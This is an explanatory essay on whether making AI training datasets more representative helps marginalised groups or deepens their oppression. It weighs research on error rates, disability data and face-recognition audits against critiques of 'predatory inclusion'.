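# Whether More Representative AI Datasets Help Marginalised Groups or Entrench Oppression

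## What a representative dataset is and why gaps in data cause errors

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that transcribe speech, read X-rays or screen job applicants learn from datasets, which are large collections of examples. These systems often work less well for people who appear in few of the examples, and the usual remedy is to collect more data about them. Researchers disagree about whether this helps marginalised groups, the people whom social institutions systematically leave with less power, safety or opportunity, or strengthens the arrangements that disadvantage them.

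Face analysis supports the view that more representative datasets help marginalised groups. In 2018, an audit called Gender Shades found high error rates for some groups. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) notes that companies then collected extra data on those groups to reduce the errors, and often raised overall accuracy as well.

American life insurance in the 1880s supports the pessimistic view. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, recount how insurers charged Black applicants the same premiums as white applicants for two-thirds of the benefit. The companies cited the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans, as would be expected so soon after slavery. Activists argued that death rates could change and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed,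 and they won anti-discrimination laws in several Northern states from 1884 onwards. Fuller records on Black Americans would have made the insurers' tables more exact without changing the unequal terms.

### How a gap in the data becomes an error

A developer building a model to spot skin cancer gathers photographs of moles and labels each one "benign" or "malignant". Training software runs the photographs through the model, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average error. After many rounds, the model can classify new photographs, provided they resemble the ones in the dataset.

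The word "average" explains much of what goes wrong for a scarce group. If two photographs in a hundred show dark skin, mistakes on those two barely move the average, and the adjustments mostly follow the other ninety-eight. Scarcity also leaves the model short of evidence. Anybody's recordings will teach a speech recogniser English vocabulary, but only people with a particular accent can supply the sounds of that accent. Rolf and colleagues express this in a formula that estimates a group's error from two counts:

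group error ≈ a / g^p + b / n^q + c

Here g is the number of training records from the group and n is the total number of training records. Adding records from the group shrinks both the g and n terms, while adding records from anyone else shrinks only the n term. The constant c is the error that remains however many records are added. The other letters vary with the task. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to photographs of animals and vehicles, nearly all the improvement came from a group's own records. When they fitted it to book reviews, where the task was to predict the reader's rating, reviews from other genres also helped considerably. They caution that the fitted values are unstable, so the formula is more useful for describing the pattern than for forecasting a particular error rate.

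A model can have a low overall error rate and still fail a small group badly, because the overall rate is an average of the groups' rates weighted by their size. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the records, and the model gets 30% of that group's cases wrong and 5% of everyone else's. Out of 10,000 cases, it misjudges 60 of the group's 200 and 490 of the remaining 9,800. That makes 550 errors, or 5.5%, which is close to the rate for most people but far below the group's 30%. Halving the group's error rate would only reduce the overall rate to 5.2%. Even if the model got all of the group's cases wrong, its overall error rate would be only 6.9%.

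Giving a group a larger share of the data does not always fix this. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific dataset. They kept the dataset the same size and varied one group's share of it from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any, but a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

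How differently the model already encoded the two subgroups internally, among records with the same label, predicted which of these would happen. The subgroup's earlier scarcity and the model's earlier performance on it did not. Where the encodings largely overlapped, training on one subgroup carried over to the other. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race changed little, while balancing it by imaging procedure or camera view raised average subgroup accuracy by about three percentage points.

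This corrects the common assumption, but less broadly than it may seem to. Alloula and colleagues swapped records between groups and did not test the effect of adding new records. Their groupings were also coarse, so a finding that the balance of white and non-white patients makes no difference could hide one ethnic group for whom it does. They acknowledge the risk that someone will cite their work to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

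### What "representative" means

Representativeness is how far a dataset covers the people a system will affect, either in proportion to their numbers or in enough quantity to serve each group. Chasalow and Levy call "representative" a suitcase word, one that packs several meanings together. They trace its statistical meaning to the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed studying a population through an "approximate miniature" of it instead of counting everyone. In a miniature, a group with 2% of the population gets 2% of the records. This suits a pollster who wants a national average better than it suits someone building a model, because 2% of a modest dataset may be only a handful of people. A perfectly proportional dataset can therefore produce the hidden failure worked out above.

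Having enough records for each group is a different goal, which some researchers take to mean equal numbers from every group. Under the formula from Rolf and colleagues, if groups differ only in size, the mix that minimises overall error gives small groups more than their proportional share but less than an equal one. Small groups get more than their share because an extra record helps most where the model has seen least. If the part of the 2% group's error that depends on its own records halves whenever those records double (p = 1), the group should supply 12.5% of the training data. If that part falls more slowly (p = ½, close to what they measured on the animal and vehicle photographs), it should supply about 7%. Real groups differ in more than size, so these numbers illustrate the direction of the adjustment and are not suitable as targets.

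A dataset can include many examples from a group and still miss the variety within it. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, imagine a system for detecting hate speech in Portuguese. The word "bicha" means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil, so a random sample from the web, where most Portuguese posts are Brazilian, would represent Portugal poorly and Angola or Mozambique even worse. Taking equal numbers of posts from each country would help only if the posts were varied, since near-duplicate posts from Mozambique, for example, would add little. If Portugal had ten times as many hateful expressions as Brazil, good coverage might require ten times as many examples from Portugal, even though it is a much smaller country.

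A common shortcut is to give a group's few available records more weight during training. Rolf and colleagues found that this helped most when the group was almost absent from the data, but that a better mix of data helped more. Extra weight also cannot supply missing variety, and Bergman and colleagues compare it to making copies of the same person.

In a dataset of 10,000 records, the 2% group would have 200 records under proportionality, 1,250 under the formula with p = 1, and 5,000 under equality between two groups. The number needed for coverage cannot be determined until someone finds out how the group's members differ from one another.

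*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) compared ways of sampling census records of Californian workers. Each sample contained about 31,000 people and was used to fit a simple model that predicts income. One sample matched the population by age, sex and race. Another favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics, so as to cover the whole range evenly. The matched sample gave the lower overall error (0.79 against 0.83, in squared error on a logarithmic scale), but the even sample gave more similar predictions for white people, who were 62% of the data, and Native Americans, who were 0.9%. A score for the difference between the two groups' predictions, where zero means no difference, was 0.24 with the matched sample and 0.16 with the even one. Actual incomes differ between the groups, so closer predictions are not necessarily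 more accurate, but a second score that takes actual income into account also showed a smaller disparity. Neither score is the error rate for Native Americans, so these scores don't show whether predictions for them became more accurate.

Dataset builders rarely say which meaning they intend. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. About 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to proportionality, sometimes both, and ten claimed their datasets were representative without giving a reason.

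### Training data, evaluation data and depiction

Developers test a model on evaluation data, which they keep separate from the training data. Gaps in evaluation data can hide the errors that gaps in training data cause. Bergman and colleagues think gaps in evaluation data may be the greater challenge because they are so hard to detect. An evaluation set of 1,000 people drawn in proportion would contain about 20 from the 2% group, too few to estimate their error rate precisely. A set that left the group out would give a reassuringly low error rate of 5%. Bergman and colleagues sampled 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets and found that only three explicitly considered groups when assembling their data. Roughly a third had built on existing datasets, and roughly a third had gathered material from the web.

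They also warn against confusing the people a system affects with the people who use it. A police officer may use a face recognition system, but a mistake harms the person in the photograph, so an evaluation has to cover the people photographed.

Presence in a dataset is also different from depiction, which is how the data or a model's output portrays a group, though the literature often calls both "representation". ImageNet, a very large collection of pictures that researchers have long used to train image recognisers, included photographs of people filed under offensive categories, including racial slurs. Adding more photographs with the same labels would have increased those people's presence but still depicted them offensively. Over-representation can also be a problem. Bergman and colleagues point out that predictive policing systems in the United States over-represent African Americans,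 whose communities have little say in how those systems are designed or tested.

### Oppression, and who counts as disabled

Critics of the "more data" remedy often describe the danger as oppression. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the word a structural sense in 1990. As Naudts quotes her in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (2024), oppression consists in "systematic institutional processes" that keep some people from learning and using satisfying skills in settings society recognises, or from expressing their view of social life where others can listen. Oppression in this sense is harm that ordinary rules and institutions do to a group. It requires no ill will from any individual, so the life insurers could have contributed to it while sincerely believing their arithmetic.

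Young distinguished five forms of oppression. Exploitation is using one group's work to benefit others, and marginalisation is exclusion from useful participation in society. Powerlessness is having to take orders with little authority of one's own. Cultural imperialism makes the dominant group's experience the norm for everyone, and violence includes the constant threat of attack that members of some groups face. Naudts finds exploitation in how datasets are made, because workers in low-income countries label violent and sexual material, often with little psychological support, so that users elsewhere see less of it. Young used a separate word, domination, for excluding people from decisions about the rules they live under, so a group can be fully represented in a dataset and still be dominated if it has no say over how the dataset is used.

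Ableism, which treats non-disabled bodies and minds as the standard and disabled ones as inferior, comes closest to what Young meant by cultural imperialism. How it bears on data depends on what disability is, and there are two competing accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry, the medical model attributes the limits disabled people (some prefer "people with disabilities") face to their bodies and minds. The social model attributes them to a society that excludes people with impairments, through deliberate segregation or through buildings and routines designed without them in mind. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British group, wrote in 1976 that "Disabled people are therefore an oppressed group in society." Critics object that strong versions of the social model play down pain, fatigue and other effects of impairment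 itself. Defenders reply that the model doesn't deny these effects but reserves the word "disability" for the part society imposes.

The definition of disability determines who a dataset counts as disabled. Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022), in *Definition drives design*, describe a person with diagnosed chronic pain who has good medication and support. That person may meet the medical criteria for disability yet face few barriers in daily life. Somebody with severe arthritis may be shut out of any workplace that demands much walking, yet lack a diagnosis that satisfies the official definition. A dataset built from diagnosis records would include the person in pain and could miss the person with arthritis, while one built from accounts of what people are prevented from doing could well do the opposite. Either dataset might be called proportional to the disabled population, because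 each definition produces its own count of that population. According to Newman-Griffis and colleagues, the medical definition still prevails in policy, employment and medicine across much of the global North, so it probably underlies most of the records a developer can get.

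## The argument that fuller representation can deepen injustice, and the replies

Besides defining the group a dataset covers, the people who build it decide what the system is for, where its records come from and whether anybody may refuse. Adding records changes none of these decisions, and critics of the "more data" remedy start from them. No single critic sets out the whole argument, but together they supply four premises.

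1. Institutions build and use AI systems for purposes of their own, and some of those purposes harm marginalised groups.
2. Adding records about a group can make a system more accurate for its members, but it does not change the system's purpose or give the group a say in it.
3. Collecting and using the extra records does harm in at least one of four ways. The system becomes better at a harmful task; the data come without real consent or put the group at risk; the categories used for inclusion fix a demeaning view of the group; or the repaired dataset lends a harmful system legitimacy and diverts effort from changing institutions.
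4. That harm outweighs what the group gains from fewer errors.

If all four premises are true, fuller representation leaves the group worse off. One real case would show that this can happen, but showing that it always happens is far harder, because premises 3 and 4 would have to be true of every system, including those a group has asked for.

### Inclusion on someone else's terms

People were suspicious of inclusion before the idea was applied to AI. In 2012 Sara Ahmed, a feminist scholar who studied diversity work in universities, described inclusion as a technology, meaning a technique for managing people. It turns "strangers into subjects", who gain entry by consenting to the terms on offer. Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, applies Ahmed's idea to data. In this account, a company admits that its product fails some group, promises to do better, and then collects more data or adds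 more boxes to a form. The discussion turns to how to build the product inclusively, and hardly anyone considers rejecting it.

One of Hoffmann's examples is the dating app Tinder, which added gender options after reports that other users were harassing transgender people. She grants that finer controls can reduce harm to individuals, but objects that they leave transgender users to manage their own safety while the company avoids answering to them.

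Hoffmann makes a weaker and a stronger version of her claim. The weaker version is that inclusion "too often" makes oppressive conditions seem normal unless it comes with upheavals in the hierarchy of power. By the end of the article, she drops that condition and claims that inclusion reinforces the sources of the violence it is meant to address. Her evidence supports the weaker version better, since she describes her collection of mission statements, product changes and advertisements as selective.

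Predatory inclusion means giving a group access to something it was shut out of, but on terms that harm it. Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's *Race for Profit* (2019) applies the idea to American housing finance. After lenders had turned Black buyers away for decades, federal programmes set out to encourage Black homeownership. Estate agents and lenders then sought out the Black women most likely to miss their payments, because foreclosures multiplied their profits. By the end of the 1970s the programmes had led to tens of thousands of foreclosures. Black buyers had gained access to mortgages "on more expensive and comparatively unequal terms", in Taylor's words, quoted in *The Roots of Racial and Spatial Inequality*, a review from the African American Intellectual History Society. Another of the society's reviews, *The American Dream and the Urban Crisis*, stresses that on Taylor's account the harm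 came from the reforms' structure, which put most of the risk on the buyers least able to bear it, rather than from their failure.

Djanegara, in *How do we want to be recognized?*, extends the term "predatory inclusion" to collecting more diverse face images. The comparison with home lending is only partly apt. Black homebuyers wanted houses, and fair loans would have served them well, so the injustice lay in the loan terms. Few people want to be included in a police face search under any conditions. The term therefore best fits cases where a group wants the product, such as speech recognition that works for its members, but is charged too much for it or has to give up too much privacy or do too much work to get it.

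### When the system gets better at a harmful task

Hoffmann notes that American officials used census data to help intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The information that harmed these families was correct, and they would probably have been better off if the count had been less complete.

Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019), in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, make the same point about present-day systems. Their report grew out of a workshop of disability scholars and AI developers. They warn that AI can do harm when it works exactly as its designers intended, citing the systems US immigration authorities use to track and detain migrants. Djanegara asks whether researchers should gather more data at all about people who are already heavily watched, when the result may be a tool for watching them further.

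Better data makes a system more harmful only if a correct result itself harms the person concerned, or if greater accuracy leads institutions to use the system so much more that the remaining errors do more total harm than before. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 face searches on members of one group, and the system finds the right person 700 times and the wrong person 100 times. With better data, it finds the right person 900 times and the wrong person 20 times. If the police are persecuting the group, being found is the harm, and the number of people harmed rises from 800 to 920. If they are looking for missing people, only the wrong matches do harm, and these fall from 100 to 20. Wrong matches would then exceed the original 100 only if the police ran more than five times as many searches.

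Xiang, Sony's head of AI ethics, makes the strongest reply in the law article *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (2022). Xiang calls people "seen" if developers have collected and processed images of their faces or bodies to build a system, and "unseen" if developers used no images of them or of people like them. People are "mis-seen" if the finished system works badly on them, for instance by failing to detect them, confusing them with somebody else or labelling innocent behaviour as shoplifting.

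The dilemma is that people want to avoid being either identified or misidentified, but a system generally learns to identify members of a group accurately from images of that group. Being underrepresented in the data gives a group little protection. American police used face recognition on communities of colour even though it was less reliable for them, and wrongly arrested several Black men because of false matches.

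Being mis-seen also does harm outside policing. Xiang imagines a day on which a person's phone, train fare, café payment and office door all depend on recognition software that fails for people like them. They queue for a human check, arrive late, borrow money from a colleague and wait while a security guard questions whether they work there. In the evening the office lights go out because the building detects nobody inside. Few of these incidents would give grounds for a lawsuit, but together they amount to second-class treatment. Xiang admits the scenario is extreme, since commercial systems rarely fail one person so consistently.

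Xiang also distinguishes the images used to develop a system from those used to run it. A face search compares each new image with a reference set of faces whose identities are known. Being in the reference set exposes a person to surveillance, whereas an anonymous photograph in the training data generally doesn't. This reply works well for the person photographed but less well for the group, because better training data makes the system work better on everyone who resembles that person. Xiang says only that including people in the data does not "necessarily" affect whether a system will be used on them. A police force that had hesitated because of the error rate would have one less reason to hesitate. Much of the disagreement depends on how much accuracy drives use, which neither Xiang nor the critics measure.

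For tools that predict reoffending, extra records may not even improve accuracy. Black people in the United States have faced higher arrest rates for drug crimes than their rate of offending would explain. As Xiang notes, gathering more arrest records on them would not correct such a tool. The tool would instead get better at predicting whom the police arrest.

### When the data come at the group's expense

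Djanegara recounts that Google's contractors, while trying to diversify a face dataset, sought scans from Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta and paid them with $5 gift cards. People who needed money and knew little about the project were in a poor position to refuse.

Disabled people can face serious risks even when they give their data willingly. Whittaker and colleagues describe a workshop participant whose anxiety disorder led an insurer to refuse them life insurance. The paper also quotes the poet Jillian Weise, whose prosthetic leg records how much she walks. Her technicians advised her to walk an average amount, and she worries that her insurer could use the data to decide she hasn't used the leg enough to justify the next one.

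The danger depends heavily on a country's institutions. In France, people with rare illnesses formed a co-operative to pool their data, hoping to improve their health. Whittaker and colleagues think the same project could be dangerous in a country that does not guarantee health care, where members might lose their insurance or jobs by disclosing their illnesses. They add that once such data has been collected, it is hard to prevent harmful reuse, whatever the original purpose.

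Consent from the people in a dataset also cannot cover the people on whom the finished system is used. Researchers have proposed diagnosing Parkinson's disease from the way people move a computer mouse. Even if everyone who supplied training data for such a system had agreed, it could expose the condition in others who never disclosed it. Xiang sees a related weakness in privacy law, which treats signing a form as control, although many people cannot understand the form or negotiate its terms. As an alternative, Xiang considers regulating which uses are acceptable, so that people need not rely on the form alone, though regulators would then have to judge well which uses to allow.

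This part of the case against fuller data describes common practice well, but it would count against representativeness itself only if nobody could collect enough data without such risks. The French co-operative suggests that in some settings a group can pool its own data willingly and at tolerable risk. In other settings, the members with most to lose from disclosure will sensibly stay out, and the dataset will still lack their data.

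### When the categories misdescribe the group

Making a dataset representative requires dividing people into groups and deciding who belongs in each. Whittaker and colleagues think disability is harder to classify this way than most identities. It covers conditions as different as asthma, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Many are invisible, and some come and go within a day. They conclude that adding categories to a dataset "won't work" to ensure disabled people are represented, and may require more intrusive monitoring.

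Guessing people's identities in order to label them makes the injustice worse. Participants in one workshop reported that online workers paid by the task label people in datasets as disabled with little evidence. FairFace, a dataset built to balance race, gender and age, relied on similar workers to guess those traits from photographs. As Xiang explains, its makers accepted a label if at least two workers agreed and otherwise discarded the image. This procedure could remove multiracial, non-binary and transgender people from a dataset meant to include more kinds of people. Djanegara objects to the premise of such labelling, because race and gender are social identities that can't be determined from a photograph, even if it offers clues.

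Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, examine the problem in medicine. Researchers have trained software to diagnose autism from children's facial expressions and repetitive movements, using data from children who already have a diagnosis. Doctors have tended to miss autism in girls and in children from ethnic minorities, so the software may miss it too. A approach concerned only with fairness would add more of these children to the data, but Bennett and Keyes argue that this would still use software to strengthen psychiatrists' authority over who counts as autistic, and would give even less weight to what patients say about themselves. They also question the assumption that an earlier diagnosis is better, since the label can lead to harmful behavioural therapies.

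They show that better data is not enough, but not that it makes things worse, and they call fairness "an improvement over inaction". A girl whom the software wrongly judges not to be autistic may lose support she needs. To show that fixing this error would do net harm, they would have to show that the newly diagnosed children suffer more from the label than they gain from the support, or that the software would never have come into use without the fix.

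Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, turn this kind of criticism into a framework for research. "Crip" is a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed, and to crip something is to expose the idea of normality built into it. The framework has three tenets:

- **Expose disability politics.** Ask who has the power to define disability and which bodies and minds a system treats as normal. A designer might support autistic ways of communicating instead of training autistic people to make eye contact.
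- **Honour "cripistemologies".** The word means knowledge that comes from living with a disability. Many navigation aids steer blind people towards the widest open space, although objects along the way often serve them as landmarks.
- **Respect crip labour.** Count the work disabled people do to make things accessible. A system that adapts to each user may ask disabled people to record samples and correct mistakes before it works for them.

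Tang and colleagues acknowledge that more representative datasets have brought real progress, but object that few project teams ask who chose the system's goals or decided which labels were correct. A navigation aid trained on ten times as many recordings from blind people would still send them into open space if sighted designers had defined that as the best route. Their framework is meant to prompt such questions and does not prescribe a method, so it cannot by itself show whether a given dataset will do more good than harm.

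Bonnielin Swenor, a disabled researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gives the most direct reply to the distrust of categories. In her part of Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues (2024), *Disability data futures*, she calls better disability data foundational to AI. Nobody can show that a system is biased against disabled people without identifying which people in the data are disabled. Existing measures mostly cover what a person can and cannot do, so they miss many people with long COVID, other chronic conditions or psychiatric disabilities. Survey methods exclude others. Of thirty nationally representative US federal surveys, none had procedures to make taking part accessible to disabled people.

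Swenor and the critics agree that current categories are poor and that disabled people should help to replace them. But Whittaker and colleagues doubt that any fixed scheme can capture disability, whereas Swenor regards undercounting as a fault that can be repaired. The charge that categories demean a group is strongest where outsiders assign the label and use it to make an important decision. A benefits office that uses software to decide who is "really" disabled, for example, needs a single verdict, which the person must live with. An auditor, by contrast, can ask people to describe themselves, allow several answers and use the replies only to compare error rates.

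### When a better dataset makes a harmful system respectable

The same face recognition software that helps police can also help blind people by telling them who has just walked into the room. Bennett and Keyes worry that developers will use this benefit to justify surveillance technology in general, and that anyone who objects will seem to oppose helping blind people. Making the software work equally well for every race and gender would strengthen that justification without preventing misuse.

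The historian Mara Mills uses the term "assistive pretext" for a related pattern, in which a company presents a technology as help for disabled people, uses them to attract funding or goodwill, and drops them when a larger market appears. Whittaker and colleagues cite her research on the telephone company AT&T, which featured deaf people in its publicity but was not committed to serving them. They see a modern parallel in automatic lip-reading, which its promoters present as an aid to conversation but which could also let strangers monitor what people say in public.

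Hoffmann explains why companies might welcome criticism of their datasets. Fixing the data earns them good press and gives them more detailed information about users, which they can sell or use for marketing. It may also keep regulators away. And it frames the problem as one for engineers, which leaves companies in charge of the solution.

A repaired dataset entrenches oppression in this way only if the system is harmful even when it is accurate, the repair softens opposition, and the effort spent on it would otherwise have gone to something better. The last two conditions are hard to check because nobody can observe what campaigners and officials would have done without the repair. Hoffmann documents companies' statements but did not set out to measure whether resistance weakened.

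The history of face recognition in the United States counts against the strongest form of Hoffmann's claim, because opposition grew even after companies had diversified their datasets. In New Orleans, according to Djanegara, a coalition that included Black youth, sex workers and musicians won a ban on the city's use of the technology, and campaigners elsewhere won other bans. Xiang reports that IBM abandoned its face recognition programme partly because of the controversy over the photographs in its more diverse dataset, so the attempt at inclusion gave opponents a new objection. Hoffmann's claim may well fit less famous products better, since they have no organised opponents.

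### Weighing these harms against being left out

Anyone arguing against inclusion also has to consider the harm exclusion does. *Health data poverty* (2021), a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, uses its title term for people's inability to benefit from a discovery or innovation because too little data about them exists. The harm goes beyond errors in existing tools. HDR UK, Britain's national institute for health data, points out in *Experts warn of risk of 'data poverty'* that researchers and companies are less likely to develop useful products for a population when they lack relevant data. This loss is easy to overlook because there is no faulty system to audit.

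The idea assumes that the innovation is good for people and will reach them, which the critics would question. *Health data poverty* concedes that it relies on this assumption, since it promises fairer care only if somebody delivers the tools sustainably and at scale. Patients who cannot afford a clinic gain nothing from a diagnostic tool used there, however well the data covers them.

The critics do not recommend leaving disabled people out of datasets. Whittaker and colleagues warn that a driverless car may fail to recognise wheelchair users if its training data contains none, and they describe the call for more data as an intuitive response to a serious threat. They want to move from inclusion to "agency and control". Bennett and Keyes want justice, rather than fairness, to guide work on AI and disability. They would centre that work on disabled people who face several kinds of disadvantage,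 because otherwise AI may help only the most privileged.

### Which premises survive

Few dispute Premise 1. Even Xiang, who defends collecting more diverse images, considers bans on police face recognition reasonable given its current problems.

Premise 2 also holds, but if extra records do not give a group power, missing records do not either. The wrongful arrests show that being scarce in the data does little to protect a group that has no say over how police use the system.

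Premise 3 is true of many real systems, but not all. Suppose wheelchair users agree to provide pictures of themselves, for fair pay, to help a car avoid hitting pedestrians. The task benefits them, and the label "person using a wheelchair" is accurate and not insulting. A critic could still say that the pictures strengthen a powerful industry. In 2019 Whittaker and colleagues counted only about five American companies able to create AI at scale. But the power added by one set of pictures matters far less than the risk of being run over, so premise 4 would fail here even if premise 3 did not.

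The internment of Japanese Americans shows that fuller data can deepen injustice, though it doesn't have to, as the wheelchair example shows. Most of the critics argue that it tends to do so as long as the same people hold power. None of them measures how often this happens, and the frequency probably differs between hospitals, welfare offices and police forces.

Hoffmann and Swenor still disagree about the order in which better data and social change should come. Hoffmann expects inclusion to serve the powerful unless the hierarchy changes too. Swenor sees data as one way to bring about change, provided disabled people take part in every stage of the work. The Black activists who fought life insurers in the 1880s offer some support for Hoffmann's view, since their case did not rest on better data. Swenor's view finds some support in the modern campaign against face recognition. Campaigners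 could cite high error rates for darker-skinned women only because auditors had first assembled a set of faces and labelled them by skin tone and gender.

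## Face recognition: adding darker-skinned faces to the data

The error rates those campaigners cited came from Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin type and gender. They ran the photographs through products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The highest error rate among the three products was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

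Guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person. Face recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the software so that photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software reports a match when the similarity between two lists passes a threshold the operator can set. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, while a police search compares a photograph with every face in a reference set. Gender Shades did not test face matching, but companies responded to it by collecting photographs of more varied faces.

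### Where the extra faces came from

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of a million photographs of faces. Its researchers had annotated them using ten established coding schemes so that others could study fairness and accuracy. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) recounts what followed. IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had posted them under Creative Commons licences that allow reuse. In March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had not told those users. The licences cover copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, but not the wishes of the person in the picture. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, said that copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy.

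Lawsuits followed in Illinois, where a 2008 law lets residents seek compensation from companies that use their face scans without informed consent. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, cite one, *Vance v. IBM*, as evidence that the law protects people even when their photographs are already public. An early ruling let that case go ahead but did not decide whether IBM owed anybody money.

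Other companies looked for faces offline. Google's contractors paid Black homeless people for face scans with the $5 gift cards that Djanegara describes. In Zimbabwe, according to *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), a startup signed a deal with the government for the faces of millions of citizens. The deal gave it access to street cameras, transport security systems and a national face database, and nobody asked the citizens. The activist Malkia Cyril objected to the aim of such projects as well as the methods. In MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*, Cyril argued that nobody should make such an invasive technology easier to use against Black, Muslim, South Asian or undocumented people.

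Researchers were collecting photographs of faces without permission long before they worried about diversity. Two American research datasets, from 2009 and 2011, contain photographs of arrested people who had since died. Dulhanty and Wong list seven prominent public datasets from 2014 to 2018, all made without informed consent. But balancing a dataset puts more of the burden on groups with few available pictures. Raji and colleagues drew a balanced test set from a collection of celebrity photographs that was 82% white, and found that a picture of a Black celebrity was twice as likely to be included as a picture of a white one.

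### Whether the extra faces reduced the errors

In October 2019, Raji and colleagues checked three companies' products using their test set of 80 celebrities, split equally between darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and Amazon had both updated their software since earlier audits criticised them for errors in guessing gender. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was now only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited.

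The improvement did not extend to guessing age. Microsoft and Amazon each had a gap of about 29 points between groups, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Each group contained only 20 people and the groups differed in average age, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. Still, the pattern suggests that the companies fixed the task auditors had publicly criticised and left others alone.

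Microsoft credited its improvement to new data, but outsiders could not see what else it had changed. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, isolated the effect of data by training their own models. They used three collections of photographs sorted into four racial groups and three standard model designs. The smallest collection provided 180 people per group for training, and the largest 5,000. Each experiment began with a model trained on one group. Hong and colleagues then added people in batches, from either the same group or a second one, and trained a new model from scratch after each batch.

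They measured how often two photographs of the same person received a higher similarity score than photographs of two different people. Random guessing would score 50%, while 100% means that some threshold would separate all the same-person pairs from all the different-person pairs.

Every addition raised accuracy for every group. Adding people from the lowest-scoring group helped that group most and narrowed the gaps, while adding people from the highest-scoring group widened them, even if the original training data included no one from that group. A developer who wants to reduce disparities therefore needs the racial labels that critics distrust, both to find the group with the lowest score and to know which group the new pictures show.

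Adding a group's own faces did not always help that group most. In the largest collection, adding faces labelled African or Caucasian helped recognition of Asian and Indian faces more than adding Asian or Indian faces did. Hong and colleagues tested whether closer cropping of some photographs explained this, but the pattern remained. In the other two collections, the advantage of a group's own faces shrank as the initial dataset grew. Commercial datasets can be enormous (Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, claims 30 billion images), so adding faces to them may help less. The experiments also began with a group missing from the data, whereas a commercial dataset is more likely to underrepresent it.

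### Whether staying out of the data keeps a person hidden

Some people might accept that varied data improves accuracy and still want their own faces left out. Dulhanty and Wong measured how much leaving a person out of the training data affects a system's ability to recognise them. They tested ArcFace, a leading open-source system trained on 5.2 million photographs of 93,431 people. They chose 1,000 celebrities who were in that data and 1,000 who were not, with equal numbers of men and women, and found 50 photographs of each person. In each search, they used one photograph of a celebrity to look for another, which they had mixed in with about a million pictures of other people.

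| Celebrities searched for | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.71% | 75.73% |
| Men | 78.50% | 77.30% |
| Women | 80.93% | 74.17% |

The percentages are how often the right picture ranked first. Training on a person's face raised that rate by about four percentage points, and the effect was much larger for women than for men. Dulhanty and Wong suggest that the training data may have included fewer women, so that the model learned less about women in general and relied more on having seen a particular woman. They had no skin-type labels and assumed that the two sets of celebrities had a similar mix of skin types.

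This finding qualifies Xiang's reassurance that an anonymous training photograph generally does not expose its subject to surveillance. If the person also appears in a police reference set, having been in the training data makes a correct match slightly more likely. But refusing to be in the training data does little to hide someone, because the system found three-quarters of the people it had never trained on. Refusal could keep a group hard to recognise only if nearly all its members refused, and people whose photographs are scraped from the web have no chance to refuse.

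### Errors in a British police database

British police can compare a picture from a security camera, phone or video doorbell with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software used for these searches. The false positive rate is the share of searches that return a candidate when the person pictured is not in the database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the rates in the first column below, and the second converts them into numbers of searches.

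| Person in the picture | False positive rate | Per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

Among Black people, the rate for women was almost 25 times the rate for men, which the single figure does not show. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* explains that the rates come from a low threshold. They do not show what caused the gaps. Unrepresentative data is a plausible cause, but so is neglect, since police were using version 5.5 of a product that had reached version 5.9. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias.

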